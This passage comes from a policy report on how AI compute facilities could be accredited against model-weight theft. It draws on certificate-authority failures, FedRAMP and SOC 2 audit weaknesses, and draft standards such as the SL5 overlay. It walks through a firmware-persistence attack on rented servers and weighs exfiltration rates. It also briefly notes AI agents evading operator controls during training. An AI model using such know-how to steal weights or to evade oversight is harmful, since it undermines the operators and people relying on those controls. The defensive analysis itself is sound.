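- Auditors assessed how an authority managed security, and examined its computers only in samples.
- Their reports listed only departures from the standard. Nobody reading DigiNotar's reports could tell whether the auditors had approved its weak controls or never looked at them.
- The certificate covered a future period, about which auditors can be less sure than about the past.
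- Departures from the standard did not, in practice, cost an authority its certificate. Some authorities took years to configure an important component properly.

The authorities also chose and paid their auditors, often for years at a time. The auditors denied that this affected their work, and IJzinga and Vlug did not establish that it had. As at Jensen Farms, the narrow scope of the audit is a better explanation. Dirkx adds that the audits were always announced in advance, but unannounced audits would not have helped because the auditors were not going to test the passwords.

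The Dutch government responded mainly by widening the scope of audits. In Ministerie van BZK's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2012), a letter to parliament, the interior minister promised that audits would examine the technology as well as the management system, and that reports would state what auditors had tested and found. OPTA would make its own site visits. Certificate authorities serving the government would also need monthly automated scans and yearly penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in. The minister rejected a full government takeover of the audits because it would threaten the scarce expertise in Dutch companies.

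Better communication between authorities might also have helped. The same hacker had probably broken into Comodo, a much larger certificate authority, in March 2011. IJzinga and Vlug think DigiNotar would have been at less risk if Dutch authorities had promptly received the details of that attack. An accreditor that visits every site in a sector is well placed to pass on such warnings.

### The cost of withdrawing trust

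DigiNotar did not know how many false certificates existed, and some might have been indistinguishable from real ones, so the only safe remedy was to stop trusting all DigiNotar certificates. But Dutch lawyers used them to communicate with the courts, and the port of Rotterdam needed them to clear goods through customs. Logius, the agency that ran the government's certificate scheme, planned to disconnect DigiNotar but changed its mind because of the likely disruption. It asked browser makers for more time, and Microsoft delayed an update in the Netherlands by a week.

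The government publicly withdrew its trust on 3 September and took over DigiNotar's operations. Most browser makers that still trusted DigiNotar removed it soon afterwards. OPTA ended DigiNotar's registration on 14 September, and a court declared the company bankrupt six days later. DigiNotar's receiver challenged OPTA's decision, but Rechtbank Rotterdam (2013) ruled that the regulator had been right not to give the company time to fix its problems, because the reliability of the certificates was in doubt.

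DigiNotar was small, but Comodo had about a quarter of the world market, and ENISA suggested authorities of that size might be "too large to fail". The same could be true of a compute facility that serves a popular model, so an accreditor would need to plan how the facility's customers could move elsewhere.

### Public logs

A yearly audit could not have caught an intrusion that lasted about five weeks. Certificate Transparency, a system that Google promoted after DigiNotar, lets outsiders look for false certificates all the time. It works as follows:

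1. The authority sends each new certificate to several public logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the certificate to the log.
3. The website presents the timestamps along with its certificate. Chrome and other browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate without them.
4. Anyone can search the logs. A company can watch for certificates in its own name and ask questions about any it did not order.

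The logs are *append-only*, so their operators can add entries but can't change or delete old ones without detection. The software computes a short fingerprint of each entry, combines the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats the pairing on the results until one fingerprint represents the whole log. Changing any entry would change that final fingerprint. Someone can prove that a certificate is in a log of a billion entries by supplying only about 30 fingerprints. Watchers can also check that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries.

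Under this system, DigiNotar's intruder would have had to publish the false Google certificate in a log, or browsers that enforce the system would have rejected it. Google could have found the published certificate within about a day. The logs don't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and they help only if someone checks them, which a small business may never do.

### Mozilla refuses an auditor

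In 2016 the logs helped expose dishonesty by an authority itself. Browser makers were phasing out certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated method of computing fingerprints, and blocked any with a recent issue date. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, concluded that the Chinese authority WoSign and its affiliate StartCom had evaded the block by backdating certificates.

An authority writes the issue date on its own certificates, and Ristic (2017) points out that without widespread public logs nobody can verify that date. The Register (2016) reported that Mozilla's evidence of backdating included a StartCom certificate for an Australian payments company, which had an older date but entered a public log only in June 2016. That entry alone does not prove backdating, because someone could have logged an old certificate late.

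Mozilla stopped trusting either authority's certificates if they were dated after 21 October 2016. It also announced that it would "no longer accept audits carried out by Ernst & Young Hong Kong" (Mozilla (2016)), which had audited WoSign. According to Mozilla's *CA/WoSign Issues*, Google had told Mozilla that a competent auditor should have caught many of WoSign's faults. For example, some certificates contained an advertisement and had validity periods that did not match WoSign's own documents.

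Outsiders could see these faults because they could examine the certificates. This let them in effect re-inspect the auditor's work, without the second team of inspectors that American health regulators had to send to hospitals. The penalty was also narrow enough to be usable, since Mozilla excluded one Ernst & Young office rather than the whole firm. By contrast, the Dutch Accreditation Council reviewed DigiNotar's auditor after the break-in and left its accreditation in place. That may have been fair to an auditor who had followed the scheme's rules, but it did little for people who had relied on the certificate.

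### Entrust: removal without a break-in

In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, one of the oldest certificate authorities, and later set the cut-off at the end of 11 November. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cited six years of compliance failures and broken promises to improve, which had come to light through publicly disclosed incident reports. It did not accuse Entrust of losing a key. Chrome's policy requires an authority's value to users to exceed the risk of keeping it on its list of trusted authorities, so Google could act before a disaster happened.

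Google also avoided much of the disruption that the Dutch government had feared in 2011. Certificates issued before the cut-off kept working until they expired, and websites could buy replacements from many other authorities. Chrome uses the public logs' timestamps to tell old certificates from new ones, so Entrust could not have evaded the cut-off by backdating certificates. In the WoSign case, Mozilla had relied on the certificates' own dates and threatened to remove the authorities sooner if they backdated certificates, according to SecurityWeek.

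At Peach Bottom, INPO needed the NRC's power to shut the plant. Browser makers have a similar power over certificate authorities, though they are not regulators. This is good evidence that a private gatekeeper can enforce a practice standard, at least where customers can easily switch suppliers. But the arrangement also gives a lot of power to a few companies, most of them American. The Dutch government did not fully understand how much it depended on them until they were about to disable DigiNotar's certificates.

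### Where the likeness to AI ends

A website shows its certificate to every visitor, so publishing all certificates in a log gives away few secrets. But a compute facility's records are mostly private. Training records can reveal how a laboratory builds its models, and serving records contain users' conversations. An accreditor could ask for tamper-evident logs that only inspectors may read, but it would lose the thousands of outsiders who might notice something wrong.

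Public logs also work because a false certificate is useless until a browser accepts it. Browser makers can stop trusting a stolen signing key within days. Someone who steals model weights can run them on private machines without anyone's acceptance, and nobody can cancel the stolen copy. Detecting a theft afterwards therefore achieves less at a compute facility than at a certificate authority, so preventing it matters more.

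AI has no obvious equivalent of the browser makers either. A laboratory could refuse to send its weights to a rented data centre that lacked accreditation, and the operator would lose a valuable tenant. But a laboratory that trains and serves models in its own data centres would have to enforce the requirement on itself.

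## Cloud data centres: FedRAMP, SOC 2 and ISO certificates

A company that rents computing power can rarely inspect the data centre itself, so it usually asks the operator for an auditor's report or a certificate. An operator may advertise several of these, although they cover different things. The US government has its own scheme, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), for the cloud services its agencies buy. Any accreditor of AI compute facilities will meet operators who already hold some of these documents and want them to count towards accreditation.

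### What each document establishes

In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a company's controls over its customers' data are suitably designed and operating effectively, according to the Journal of Accountancy (2026). The company first describes its system and lists its controls. The accountant then tests those controls against criteria from the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. Every report covers security, and the company can choose to add availability, confidentiality, privacy or the accuracy of its processing.

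A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. Suppose a company promises to close the accounts of departing staff within a day. For a Type 1 report, the auditor would check that the company has a sensible procedure for this. For a Type 2 report, the auditor might also pick 25 people who left during the period and check when the company closed each account.

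A SOC 2 report gives an accountant's opinion of a company's controls and is not a certification, though companies often advertise it as one. An accountant who finds that important controls failed can qualify the opinion, and the company will still have a SOC 2 report. Customers have to read the opinion and the test results to learn whether the controls worked.

An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers a management system, meaning the routines by which an organisation identifies risks to its information, chooses controls, checks whether they work and fixes them if they don't. The standard lists 93 possible controls, and an organisation can leave out any it can justify as unnecessary. The organisation also sets the scope of its certificate, so an operator with five data centres could certify only its head office and one data centre, and still truthfully advertise that it holds ISO/IEC 27001. DigiNotar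 had weak administrator passwords even though it held a certificate for its management system under other standards.

Other schemes deal with the building. ISO/IEC 22237 covers construction, power, cooling, cabling and physical security, and sorts data centres into classes by availability and protection. Uptime Institute rates sites from Tier I to Tier IV. At Tier III, engineers can take any piece of power or cooling equipment out of service without shutting down the computers. A Tier IV site should also keep running through an unplanned failure. Neither scheme checks who can log in to the servers.

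Some data centre certificates cover a contractor rather than a particular data centre. When BSI launched its data centre mark in January 2026, it announced that it had certified BK Gulf, a building contractor in the United Arab Emirates, to a module of the mark based on ISO/IEC 22237 (BSI's *Mark of Trust launched to meet global surge for data centers* (2026)). A BK Gulf manager stressed that this was "not a single-project accreditation". The certificate is some evidence that the contractor can build to the standard, but a tenant would still need evidence about its own site.

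### Carve-outs and inherited controls

When an operator leases its building from a property company, even a thorough SOC 2 report may leave that company's controls untested. The operator's auditor can test them only if the property company cooperates. More often, the auditor uses a *carve-out*, in which the report identifies what the property company does and lists the controls the operator assumes it has, such as guards and locked doors, but the auditor doesn't test them. The operator can therefore get a clean opinion even if some of those controls are missing or don't work.

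A software firm that rents accelerators from the operator can rely on the operator's report for everything the operator handles. This is called *control inheritance*, and it means that a data centre with a hundred tenants does not need a hundred audits of the same controls. But an inherited control is only as reliable as the assessment behind it. For example, the software firm may inherit physical security from the operator, whose report carves out the property company, whose own certificate covers only power and cooling. In that case, nobody has checked the guards, even though all three companies' documents may be accurate.

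An operator's report normally also lists controls that the operator expects its tenants to run, such as removing their former employees' accounts. If a tenant inherits the operator's access controls but does not run its own, the operator's auditor will not see the gap.

Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal* advises customers to ask whether a report covers the systems they depend on, when the testing took place, and what has changed since. Dates matter particularly for AI operators because they add capacity quickly, and a report on a period that ended in December provides no evidence about a server hall that opened the following March.

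### What an AI supercomputer's certificates tell a model owner

DCAI owns and operates Gefion, Denmark's flagship AI supercomputer, and rents it to companies, researchers and public bodies. DCAI (2025) announced in December that it had obtained ISO/IEC 27001 certification. It had also completed two audits, one of cybersecurity and one of privacy, under ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work other than financial audits. DCAI told customers that they could reduce their own compliance work by "leveraging DCAI's certified controls", a practice known as control inheritance.

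Someone considering whether to train a valuable model on Gefion could learn the following from the announcement:

| Question | What DCAI has announced |
|---|---|
| Does the operator manage security systematically? | An independent firm audited its management system and certified it |
| Did anyone test whether the controls work? | DCAI reports that the ISAE 3000 audits found them well designed and effective in practice, but gives no test period or exceptions |
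| Who did the certifying? | "An independent firm", which DCAI does not name |
| Which systems and sites are in scope? | A broad description, from the data centre environment to internal processes, without the formal scope statement |
| Does another company run the building, and did the auditors examine it? | Nothing specific |
| Who can reach the management plane? | Nothing |
| Would DCAI notice someone copying a checkpoint? | Nothing |

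A press release would not normally include most of these details, and DCAI may well give them to customers who ask. A model owner should request the certificate with its scope statement, the list of controls DCAI has left out, and the full ISAE 3000 reports. These documents would probably answer the first five questions. The answers to the last two depend on whether DCAI chose controls that deal with model weights, because ISO/IEC 27001 is a general standard for information security.

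### How FedRAMP works

FedRAMP gives a company much less freedom to choose what is assessed. The Obama administration created it after telling agencies in 2011 to move to cloud services. Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted services separately. FedRAMP covers services, not buildings, and one service may run in many data centres.

The usual route has worked like this:

1. The provider documents how its service meets a baseline of controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. The baseline depends on how much harm a breach could do, with about 320 controls for "Moderate" services and 410 for "High".
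2. The provider hires and pays an assessor from FedRAMP's list, who tests the controls.
3. An agency that wants the service reviews the results and decides whether to accept the risk.
4. FedRAMP reviews the evidence and lists the service as approved. Other agencies can then reuse the evidence, but each still makes its own decision.
5. The provider sends in vulnerability scans every month, and an assessor returns every year.

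FedRAMP oversees the assessors. A2LA, a private accreditation body, has traditionally checked their competence first, so they are accredited in ISO's sense of the word. FedRAMP then decides whether to recognise them. A software company that builds its product on an approved cloud can inherit the cloud's physical security and many other controls, and its assessor concentrates on the rest.

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) requires providers on this older route to have every control tested at least once every three years, and failed controls retested at the next assessment. It recommends testing every control annually but requires this only for a shorter list. Physical access control is the only physical protection on that list. The list includes software and firmware integrity checks for Moderate and High services but not for Low ones, and an accreditor of compute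 facilities would probably want these tested every year.

The rules also allow providers to use representative samples, as long as providers document and explain the samples. Samples catch common faults but often miss rare ones. If 1% of the servers in a large cluster have unauthorised firmware, a random sample of 25 has only a 22% chance of including at least one. An assessor would need a sample of about 300 for a 95% chance. A thief may need only one compromised server, so sampling is a poor way to look for deliberate tampering.

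### From screenshots to automated evidence

FedRAMP is replacing the older route with 20x, which it introduced in 2025. According to *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), an overview by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the new rules have applied to new 20x applicants since 4 July 2026 and will apply to existing approvals from 1 January 2027. FedRAMP will stop accepting applicants on the older route on 11 June 2027. It now calls its approvals "certifications", and has renamed the Low, Moderate and High levels Classes B, C and D. A new Class A is for providers working towards one of the others.

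Under 20x, assessors judge providers against *Key Security Indicators*, each of which describes a result and maps to several controls in the NIST catalogue. One indicator requires providers to change their machines by redeploying them from version-controlled files, rather than altering them directly, wherever reasonable (FedRAMP, *Key Security Indicators*, 2026). Unlike a screenshot, which shows one machine at one moment, those files let an assessor see how the provider sets up every machine.

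Assessors on both routes must now examine the measures themselves, including the underlying code where appropriate, and not just documents or screenshots. They must verify that a measure is set up correctly and also validate that it works, whereas many certificates cover only the setup. If a provider claims that a firewall blocks certain traffic, for example, assessors must check the firewall's settings and confirm that it blocks that traffic.

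Providers are supposed to automate most of this checking, so that it runs continuously and covers every machine. For things that software can't check, the pilot rules in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment* required providers to repeat their checks at least every three months. Automation largely solves the sampling problem, but the provider writes the checks, so the assessor has to work out whether they check the right things. A program that confirms that every storage system on a list is encrypted will not find a copy of the weights on an unlisted system.

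Direct evidence is also harder to fake than a demonstration. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced the indictment of a former Accenture employee, accusing her of telling colleagues to hide the true state of a cloud platform during a demonstration to FedRAMP assessors. She has pleaded not guilty. The department did not charge Accenture, which says it reported the matter to the government itself.

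FedRAMP had criticised its old monthly monitoring as little more than periodic vulnerability scanning. Providers must now file a quarterly report covering incidents, major changes and the vulnerabilities they have decided to accept. They must also report the most serious incidents in Class D systems within 15 minutes, whereas the old limit was an hour for every incident. These deadlines are much tighter than AAALAC's, but they apply only once the provider notices the incident.

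Perhaps the biggest change under FedRAMP 20x is that assessors no longer pass or fail a service. They verify and validate, and the agencies decide, according to *FedRAMP 20X Assessment* by the consultancy Elevate. This is sensible if the agencies have people who can interpret the evidence, but customers rely on accreditors mainly because most of them lack such people.

### Microsoft's government cloud

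In March 2026 the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported how FedRAMP had approved GCC High, a version of Microsoft's office software for sensitive government data. It based its account on internal memos, emails and minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

The Justice Department adopted Microsoft's GCC High in early 2020, and FedRAMP received it for review that April. FedRAMP asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where the service encrypts data as it moves between servers. Reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied this kind of detail, but that Microsoft never fully did, even for email alone. FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023, after 480 hours of work and 18 technical sessions.

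A new director restarted the review in 2024. His team examined only two of GCC High's many services and found fundamental problems, including in how quickly Microsoft fixed vulnerabilities. The reviewers reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP nevertheless approved GCC High on 26 December 2024, with conditions and a warning to agencies about unknown risks. The reviewers reasoned that refusing approval would affect the many agencies already using it.

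Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation throughout and meets the federal requirements. John Bergin, its main contact with FedRAMP, said the problem was that no standard existed for the diagrams. He also argued that FedRAMP should have taken its complaints to the assessors, since FedRAMP approves them and they had already examined the product. This objection is reasonable, because an assessor adds little beyond cost if the overseer has to repeat its work.

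But according to a former reviewer, the two firms Microsoft had hired in turn as assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, both privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that they had struggled to get the information they needed. FedRAMP encouraged assessors to pass on concerns that they did not want to raise with the clients who paid them. Kratos denies that it would sign off on a product it could not fully vet, and says its discussions with FedRAMP were not back-channelling. Coalfire declined to answer questions. The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, says assessors should put such problems in their formal findings. If the reviewer is right, an agency that read only the official assessment would not have known about the assessors' difficulties.

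ProPublica does not describe a break-in through the gaps that worried the reviewers, so GCC High may be safer than they feared. The case is stronger evidence of a problem with the approval process. Agencies could use the product while FedRAMP was reviewing it, and by 2024 so many did that FedRAMP no longer felt able to reject it. The Dutch government had the same difficulty with DigiNotar. An accreditor of compute facilities could avoid this problem by setting a deadline for its first decision and by not letting applicants advertise that they are under review.

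The documents also omitted some of the staff who worked on the systems. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to service government systems, including GCC High. Justice Department rules bar non-US citizens from such work without a waiver, but Microsoft's written security plan for the department did not mention the engineers. According to ProPublica, Microsoft says it told Justice officials about them before 2020, and that US-based "digital escorts" supervised its foreign engineers in a related product. Microsoft has since stopped using China-based engineers in government systems. Inspectors of a compute facility would similarly need to ask who administers the machines remotely, and from where.

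FedRAMP now has about two dozen staff and a budget of $10 million. The General Services Administration told ProPublica that the programme's role is to make sure agencies have enough information, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". Critics reply that many agencies lack the staff to judge security themselves, so in practice everyone relies on the provider and the assessor it pays.

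### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software to help companies pass SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 audits. In March 2026 an anonymous author who claims to work for a former client accused it of faking compliance. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, alleges that the software offered clients ready-made evidence, such as minutes of board meetings that never took place, and that Delve wrote the auditors' tests and conclusions before any auditor had looked at the evidence. Audit firms then allegedly signed the reports without checking them, and two firms allegedly handled over 99% of clients in the preceding six months.

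The main evidence is a set of leaked reports. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, DeepDelver claims that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical.

Delve denies the allegations. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, it says that it does not issue reports, that independent, licensed auditors test the controls, and that its pre-filled documents are templates for customers to edit. It argues that reports resemble each other because they follow the same standards. Its chief executive later apologised to customers for the inconvenience and admitted that Delve had fallen short of its own standards as it grew. Kaushik's *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks* attributes the posts to a cyberattack and a smear campaign. Delve offered free re-audits, removed some audit firms from its network and stopped automation that interacted with audits. One of the audit firms, Accorp,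 has denied any affiliation with Delve, according to Development Corporate.

Delve's point about templates is fair, since two companies can reasonably promise the same controls in the same words. But templates would be a weaker explanation if the reports also shared risk assessments and test procedures, which should depend on the client. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*, the AICPA has told the accountants who review other firms' audits that SOC 2 work with identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and testing does not meet professional standards. That guidance is general and makes no finding about Delve.

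Even if Delve's evidence was fake, its clients could still have been secure. One client, Scape, responded that its controls exist independently of Delve, and that the question is whether Delve properly verified them (*Our response to the Delve compliance report*, 2026). Scape may be right about its controls, but its customers wanted a report so that they would not have to rely on Scape's own assurances.

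A customer normally sees only its own supplier's report, so it cannot tell when hundreds of others are the same. The AICPA now advises reviewers who suspect a problem to compare about five SOC 2 engagements from the same firm. But accounting firms undergo peer review only once every three years, according to AICPA's *Peer Review Summary* (2025), and a new firm can issue many reports before its first review. An overseer that received every report could compare them by computer as they came in. With only a few dozen large AI training sites, it could also have someone read each report.

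## Security standards written for AI data centres

An honest auditor can still check only what the standard covers. The standards behind SOC 2 reports, FedRAMP approvals and ISO/IEC 27001 certificates grew up around ordinary business and government computing. In February 2026 an American think tank published a comparison of the most widely used ones with the architecture of a cluster that trains frontier models, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026). Its main finding is that the people who designed these standards did not have AI training in mind. The foundation doesn't consider the standards wrong, and thinks many of their controls still apply directly, but it identified six problems:

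- Ordinary data centres concentrate their defences where traffic enters and leaves. In a training cluster, an enormous amount of traffic flows between the accelerators, over a network that has no points at which to inspect or block it.
- The management plane reaches every machine, so a single compromise can spread across the whole cluster.
- Accelerators, network cards and switches all run firmware that the operator has to trust. Only a few companies make this hardware, so buyers have little power to demand better security.
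- Existing standards don't say enough about who may read or alter checkpoints, although each one contains the model's weights.
- Monitoring tools that work in an office network may not keep up with a cluster. Stopping a run to investigate also wastes expensive computing time, so managers may hesitate to do it.
- Electronic equipment gives off signals that can reveal what it is processing. Data centre standards rarely deal with these *emanations* outside classified sites.

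A standard can solve some of these problems much more easily than others. It can name checkpoints as critical data in one sentence, and an inspector could then examine who has access to the storage that holds them. Monitoring is harder because no tool yet keeps up with the cluster. Until one exists, an accreditor could only require a substitute, such as a tight limit on how much data can leave the building.

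The foundation compared documents with an architecture, so its analysis does not show that thieves have used these gaps. Operators can do more than a standard requires, although a tenant who sees only the certificate can't tell whether they have. The foundation considered only training sites with one owner and one tenant, which is the simplest case. A rented site with several tenants probably has the same problems, plus disputes over who should fix them.

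*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS, also found that no security standard exists specifically for AI data centres. The report, which drew on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, recommends writing one in phases, starting with current best practice.

### How firmware slips past a general standard

Guo and Tomlinson rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to AI data centres. An attack on a rented server could go like this:

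1. An attacker rents an entire physical server, or breaks into its management controller. Researchers have found several ways to do the latter, including insecure interfaces that give full remote access.
2. The attacker writes malicious code to a memory chip on the motherboard, which holds the firmware that starts the computer.
3. The lease ends. The operator erases the disks and reinstalls the operating system, but the malicious code survives. It would survive even if the operator replaced the disks.
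4. The next tenant loads a model. The malicious code starts before the tenant's operating system and has higher privileges, so the tenant's security software may never notice it.

SP 800-53, the NIST catalogue that FedRAMP uses, has a control that requires an organisation to protect the integrity of boot firmware, but it leaves blanks for the components to protect and the methods to use. If nobody else fills in the blanks, an operator could list its motherboards and omit the accelerators, network cards and management controllers. An assessor who found the motherboards in order would then have little reason to fail the operator.

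The foundation recommends solving such problems with an *overlay*, which fills in the catalogue's blanks for one kind of facility and adds guidance. It also recommends treating the management plane as the most sensitive network on the site, isolating it, and vetting firmware suppliers.

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security staff from AI companies and data centre operators, published a draft overlay in March 2026. In its firmware control, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) requires accelerators that handle protected weights to accept only firmware signed by the manufacturer, even if an attacker has full control of the host server.

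The draft has no separate control for management controllers. It relies partly on existing high-security standards for the rest of the server and partly on accelerators that can block the server's access to their memory. If this works, someone who takes over a management controller could still interrupt a training run but should not be able to read the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

"SL5" is short for Security Level 5, the top of a scale that the research organisation RAND introduced in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the strongest attackers that a company could probably stop from stealing its weights:

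| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

For SL5, Thiergart and colleagues imagine an attack comparable to one by 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, who spend years and up to $1 billion on it.

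RAND's levels are performance standards, like most of those AAALAC applies. AAALAC's visitors can see whether the animals are healthy, but an inspector can't hire 1,000 experts to test a data centre by attacking it. An accreditor would have to inspect a list of measures and trust the specialists who judged them sufficient for SL5. If those specialists were wrong, every facility that passed could still be vulnerable.

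### The documents of 2026

The US government's AI Action Plan calls for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. NIST's *Securing AI Data Center* (2026) describes a two-day online workshop in July as part of the agency's effort to develop them. The programme includes talks on five standards or drafts by three organisations (NIST, 2026).

| Document | Author | Scope | Status in autumn 2026 | Could a facility pass or fail? |
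|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-239 | Guo and Tomlinson for NIST | Computing environment, for training and serving | Draft; comments closed on 25 September | No, it analyses threats and gives advice |
| AI Data Center Security Standard Framework | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST | Probably the whole data centre | Under way; no public text known | Unknown |
| SL3 Standard | RAND | Presumably security at SL3 | Presented in July; no public text known | Unknown |
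| SL5 overlay, version 0.1 | Thiergart and colleagues for the SL5 Task Force | Networks, buildings, hardware, staff and suppliers, but only measures that take years to prepare | Preliminary draft | On some controls |
| AI705 | SL5 Task Force | Secure work areas and emanations | Presented in July; no public text known | Unknown |

ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* refers to NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is probably CAISI under a new name. The article reports that an executive order told agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

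The NIST draft is the only one of the five that clearly covers serving models to the public and sharing a site between tenants, but it would be hard to inspect against. For example, it advises that the gateway for users' requests "should be rigorously monitored and secured", and two inspectors could easily disagree about what counts as rigorous.

Some of the threats in the draft would be easy to turn into requirements. Guo and Tomlinson warn that if an operator doesn't properly clear an accelerator's memory after a job, the next tenant may be able to read what is left. An accreditor could require proper clearing and test it by filling the memory with a known pattern, ending the job, and looking for the pattern from another tenant's account.

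NIST may well write such requirements later. It published a threat analysis and developed an overlay for scientific supercomputers. It intends the new draft to lay the groundwork for security guidelines. But an accreditor judging a whole facility would also need the wider framework, or something like it.

NIST is also working on another of the foundation's recommendations, a shared vocabulary and set of responses for AI security incidents. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide to cover AI. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST and two other agencies have already issued ten voluntary practices for cases where AI agents evade an operator's controls during training or evaluation. These might give an accreditor a starting point for judging an operator's incident plan, a subject that version 0.1 of the SL5 overlay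 leaves mostly to other standards.

### Inside the SL5 overlay

Version 0.1 contains 43 controls in 10 of the NIST catalogue's families, such as access control and personnel security. Thiergart and colleagues chose measures that companies can't add quickly, such as shielded buildings and new chip designs. They want AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it into effect within six months of deciding to. A complete standard would add most of the controls from existing high-security baselines, so a facility that met all 43 would not necessarily be at SL5.

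The overlay's clearest controls specify details that the NIST catalogue leaves to each organisation. For example, the catalogue tells organisations to install vestibules with interlocking doors at locations they choose, while the overlay requires them at every entrance to and exit from the *Red Zones*, the secure areas where protected information may be present. An inspector can verify this by walking around the perimeter and checking each door.

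The protected weights stay in *Weight Enclaves*, isolated groups of machines that each occupy a single building. The enclaves belong to a larger network, which may include offices and other data centres but is not connected to any outside network. Two people with the company's highest clearance must be present whenever anyone is in a Red Zone, and wireless devices are forbidden there.

This design suits a laboratory that uses its best model internally to automate AI research, which is the main case the Task Force has in mind. A company that sold access to the model over the internet could not comply. The foundation's analysis also doesn't cover serving models to users, so the NIST draft is the only guidance for many of the sites that customers would most like to see accredited, such as rented data halls that run a chatbot.

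Some of the most important controls have no numerical threshold. For example, an enclave must have a physical limit on how fast data can leave it, so that a thief who defeats every other defence still needs a very long time to copy the weights. IAPS describes frontier models as terabytes in size. Copying one terabyte would take about two hours and 13 minutes at a gigabit per second, or about 93 days at a megabit per second. Compressing the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the 93 days to about 23.

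The overlay leaves each company to set its own limit based on the size of its models and the threats it expects, and lists the right threshold as an open question. An inspector could therefore measure the limit but would have no benchmark for judging it. A standard could instead set a minimum time for the whole model to leak, which would still make sense as models grow. For a one-terabyte model, a minimum of a year would mean a limit of about 250 kilobits per second, enough for roughly 5,000 words of text every second. But an SL5 attacker may be willing to spend years, so even that rate might be too high unless someone was likely to notice the leak.

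Ten of the 43 controls mainly require companies to apply another NIST publication, on supply chain risk. One of these requires "rigorous, continuous assessment of all suppliers" without defining "rigorous". An accreditor would have to write its own detailed criteria before it could fairly fail a company.

Other controls are precise but perhaps too demanding. Racks that process protected models need shielding that weakens signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. A laboratory can measure that, but Thiergart and colleagues are not sure the full figure is necessary. The overlay also requires accelerators that can block the host server's access to their memory on their own. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the server's main processor for this, and vendors don't claim that commercial designs resist physical attacks. An inspector who applied the hardware controls strictly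 in 2026 would probably have to fail any site that relied on those chips. For now, the overlay is therefore more useful as a purchasing guide for companies planning new sites than as a practice standard.

### Evidence for two requirements

The overlay's rule on links between facilities is one of the easiest to inspect. Traffic must pass through at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the traffic. Each device's cryptographic module must have passed at least Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US federal standard with four levels.

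An inspector would start by comparing the operator's list of links with the cables that leave the building, because the rule achieves little if a link is missing from the list. At each link, the inspector would trace the cable through both devices and check their models and firmware versions against the official record of validated modules. The inspector would then capture traffic between the two devices, and again after the second, to see whether both were encrypting it. Purchase records would show who made each device.

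Two inspectors should usually agree on the result, but they might miss a weakness that the devices share, since two manufacturers can use the same software library or chip. The overlay would pass these devices because it defines different suppliers as different manufacturers.

The NIST draft recommends that operators require a person's final approval for critical actions, such as putting a model into production. To check this, an inspector could list the models running on the serving machines, compute a digital fingerprint of each, and match each fingerprint to an earlier-dated approval. The inspector could then ask an engineer to deploy a harmless model without approval and see whether the system blocks it. The test is worth repeating with an administrator's account, since administrators may be able to bypass the normal process.

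This evidence would still leave a lot to the inspector's judgement. Guo and Tomlinson don't list all the critical actions, specify who may approve them, or bar engineers from approving their own requests. If the records showed one manager approving 200 requests in an afternoon, one inspector might pass the site because every model had an approval, while another might fail it because nobody could have considered that many requests properly in that time.

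The SL5 overlay has a stricter version of this control for operations on model weights. Two authorised people must approve each operation, and at least one of them must have the highest clearance. The company still decides which commands need two people, but an inspector can test whether one person acting alone can carry out any command on the company's list.

### A company that accredits itself

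US intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive information in secure facilities that need government accreditation. The rules for building them come from a directive, ICD 705. The SL5 overlay borrows many of these rules for its Red Zones, including continuous walls, floors and ceilings, a ban on windows except where safety codes require them, and guards who respond to alarms within 5 or 15 minutes. But under the overlay, the company's own chief security officer or the site's security manager grants accreditation.

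In ISO's vocabulary, that officer is a first party, so this is not third-party accreditation. In an appendix, Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance compared to government accreditation".

There are practical reasons for the choice. Government accreditors exist to protect government secrets and may lack both the authority and the staff to inspect a private facility that holds none. Waiting for them could also mean missing the goal of reaching SL5 within six months of a decision. A security officer who works at the site every day will also know it better than a visiting inspector.

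The same officer works for a company that may lose a lot of money if a new cluster sits idle. Refusing would put the officer in conflict with the people who set their pay, and nobody outside the company would know if they gave in. For years, even INPO could not get Peach Bottom's executives to fix their plant, and an employee would have much less power.

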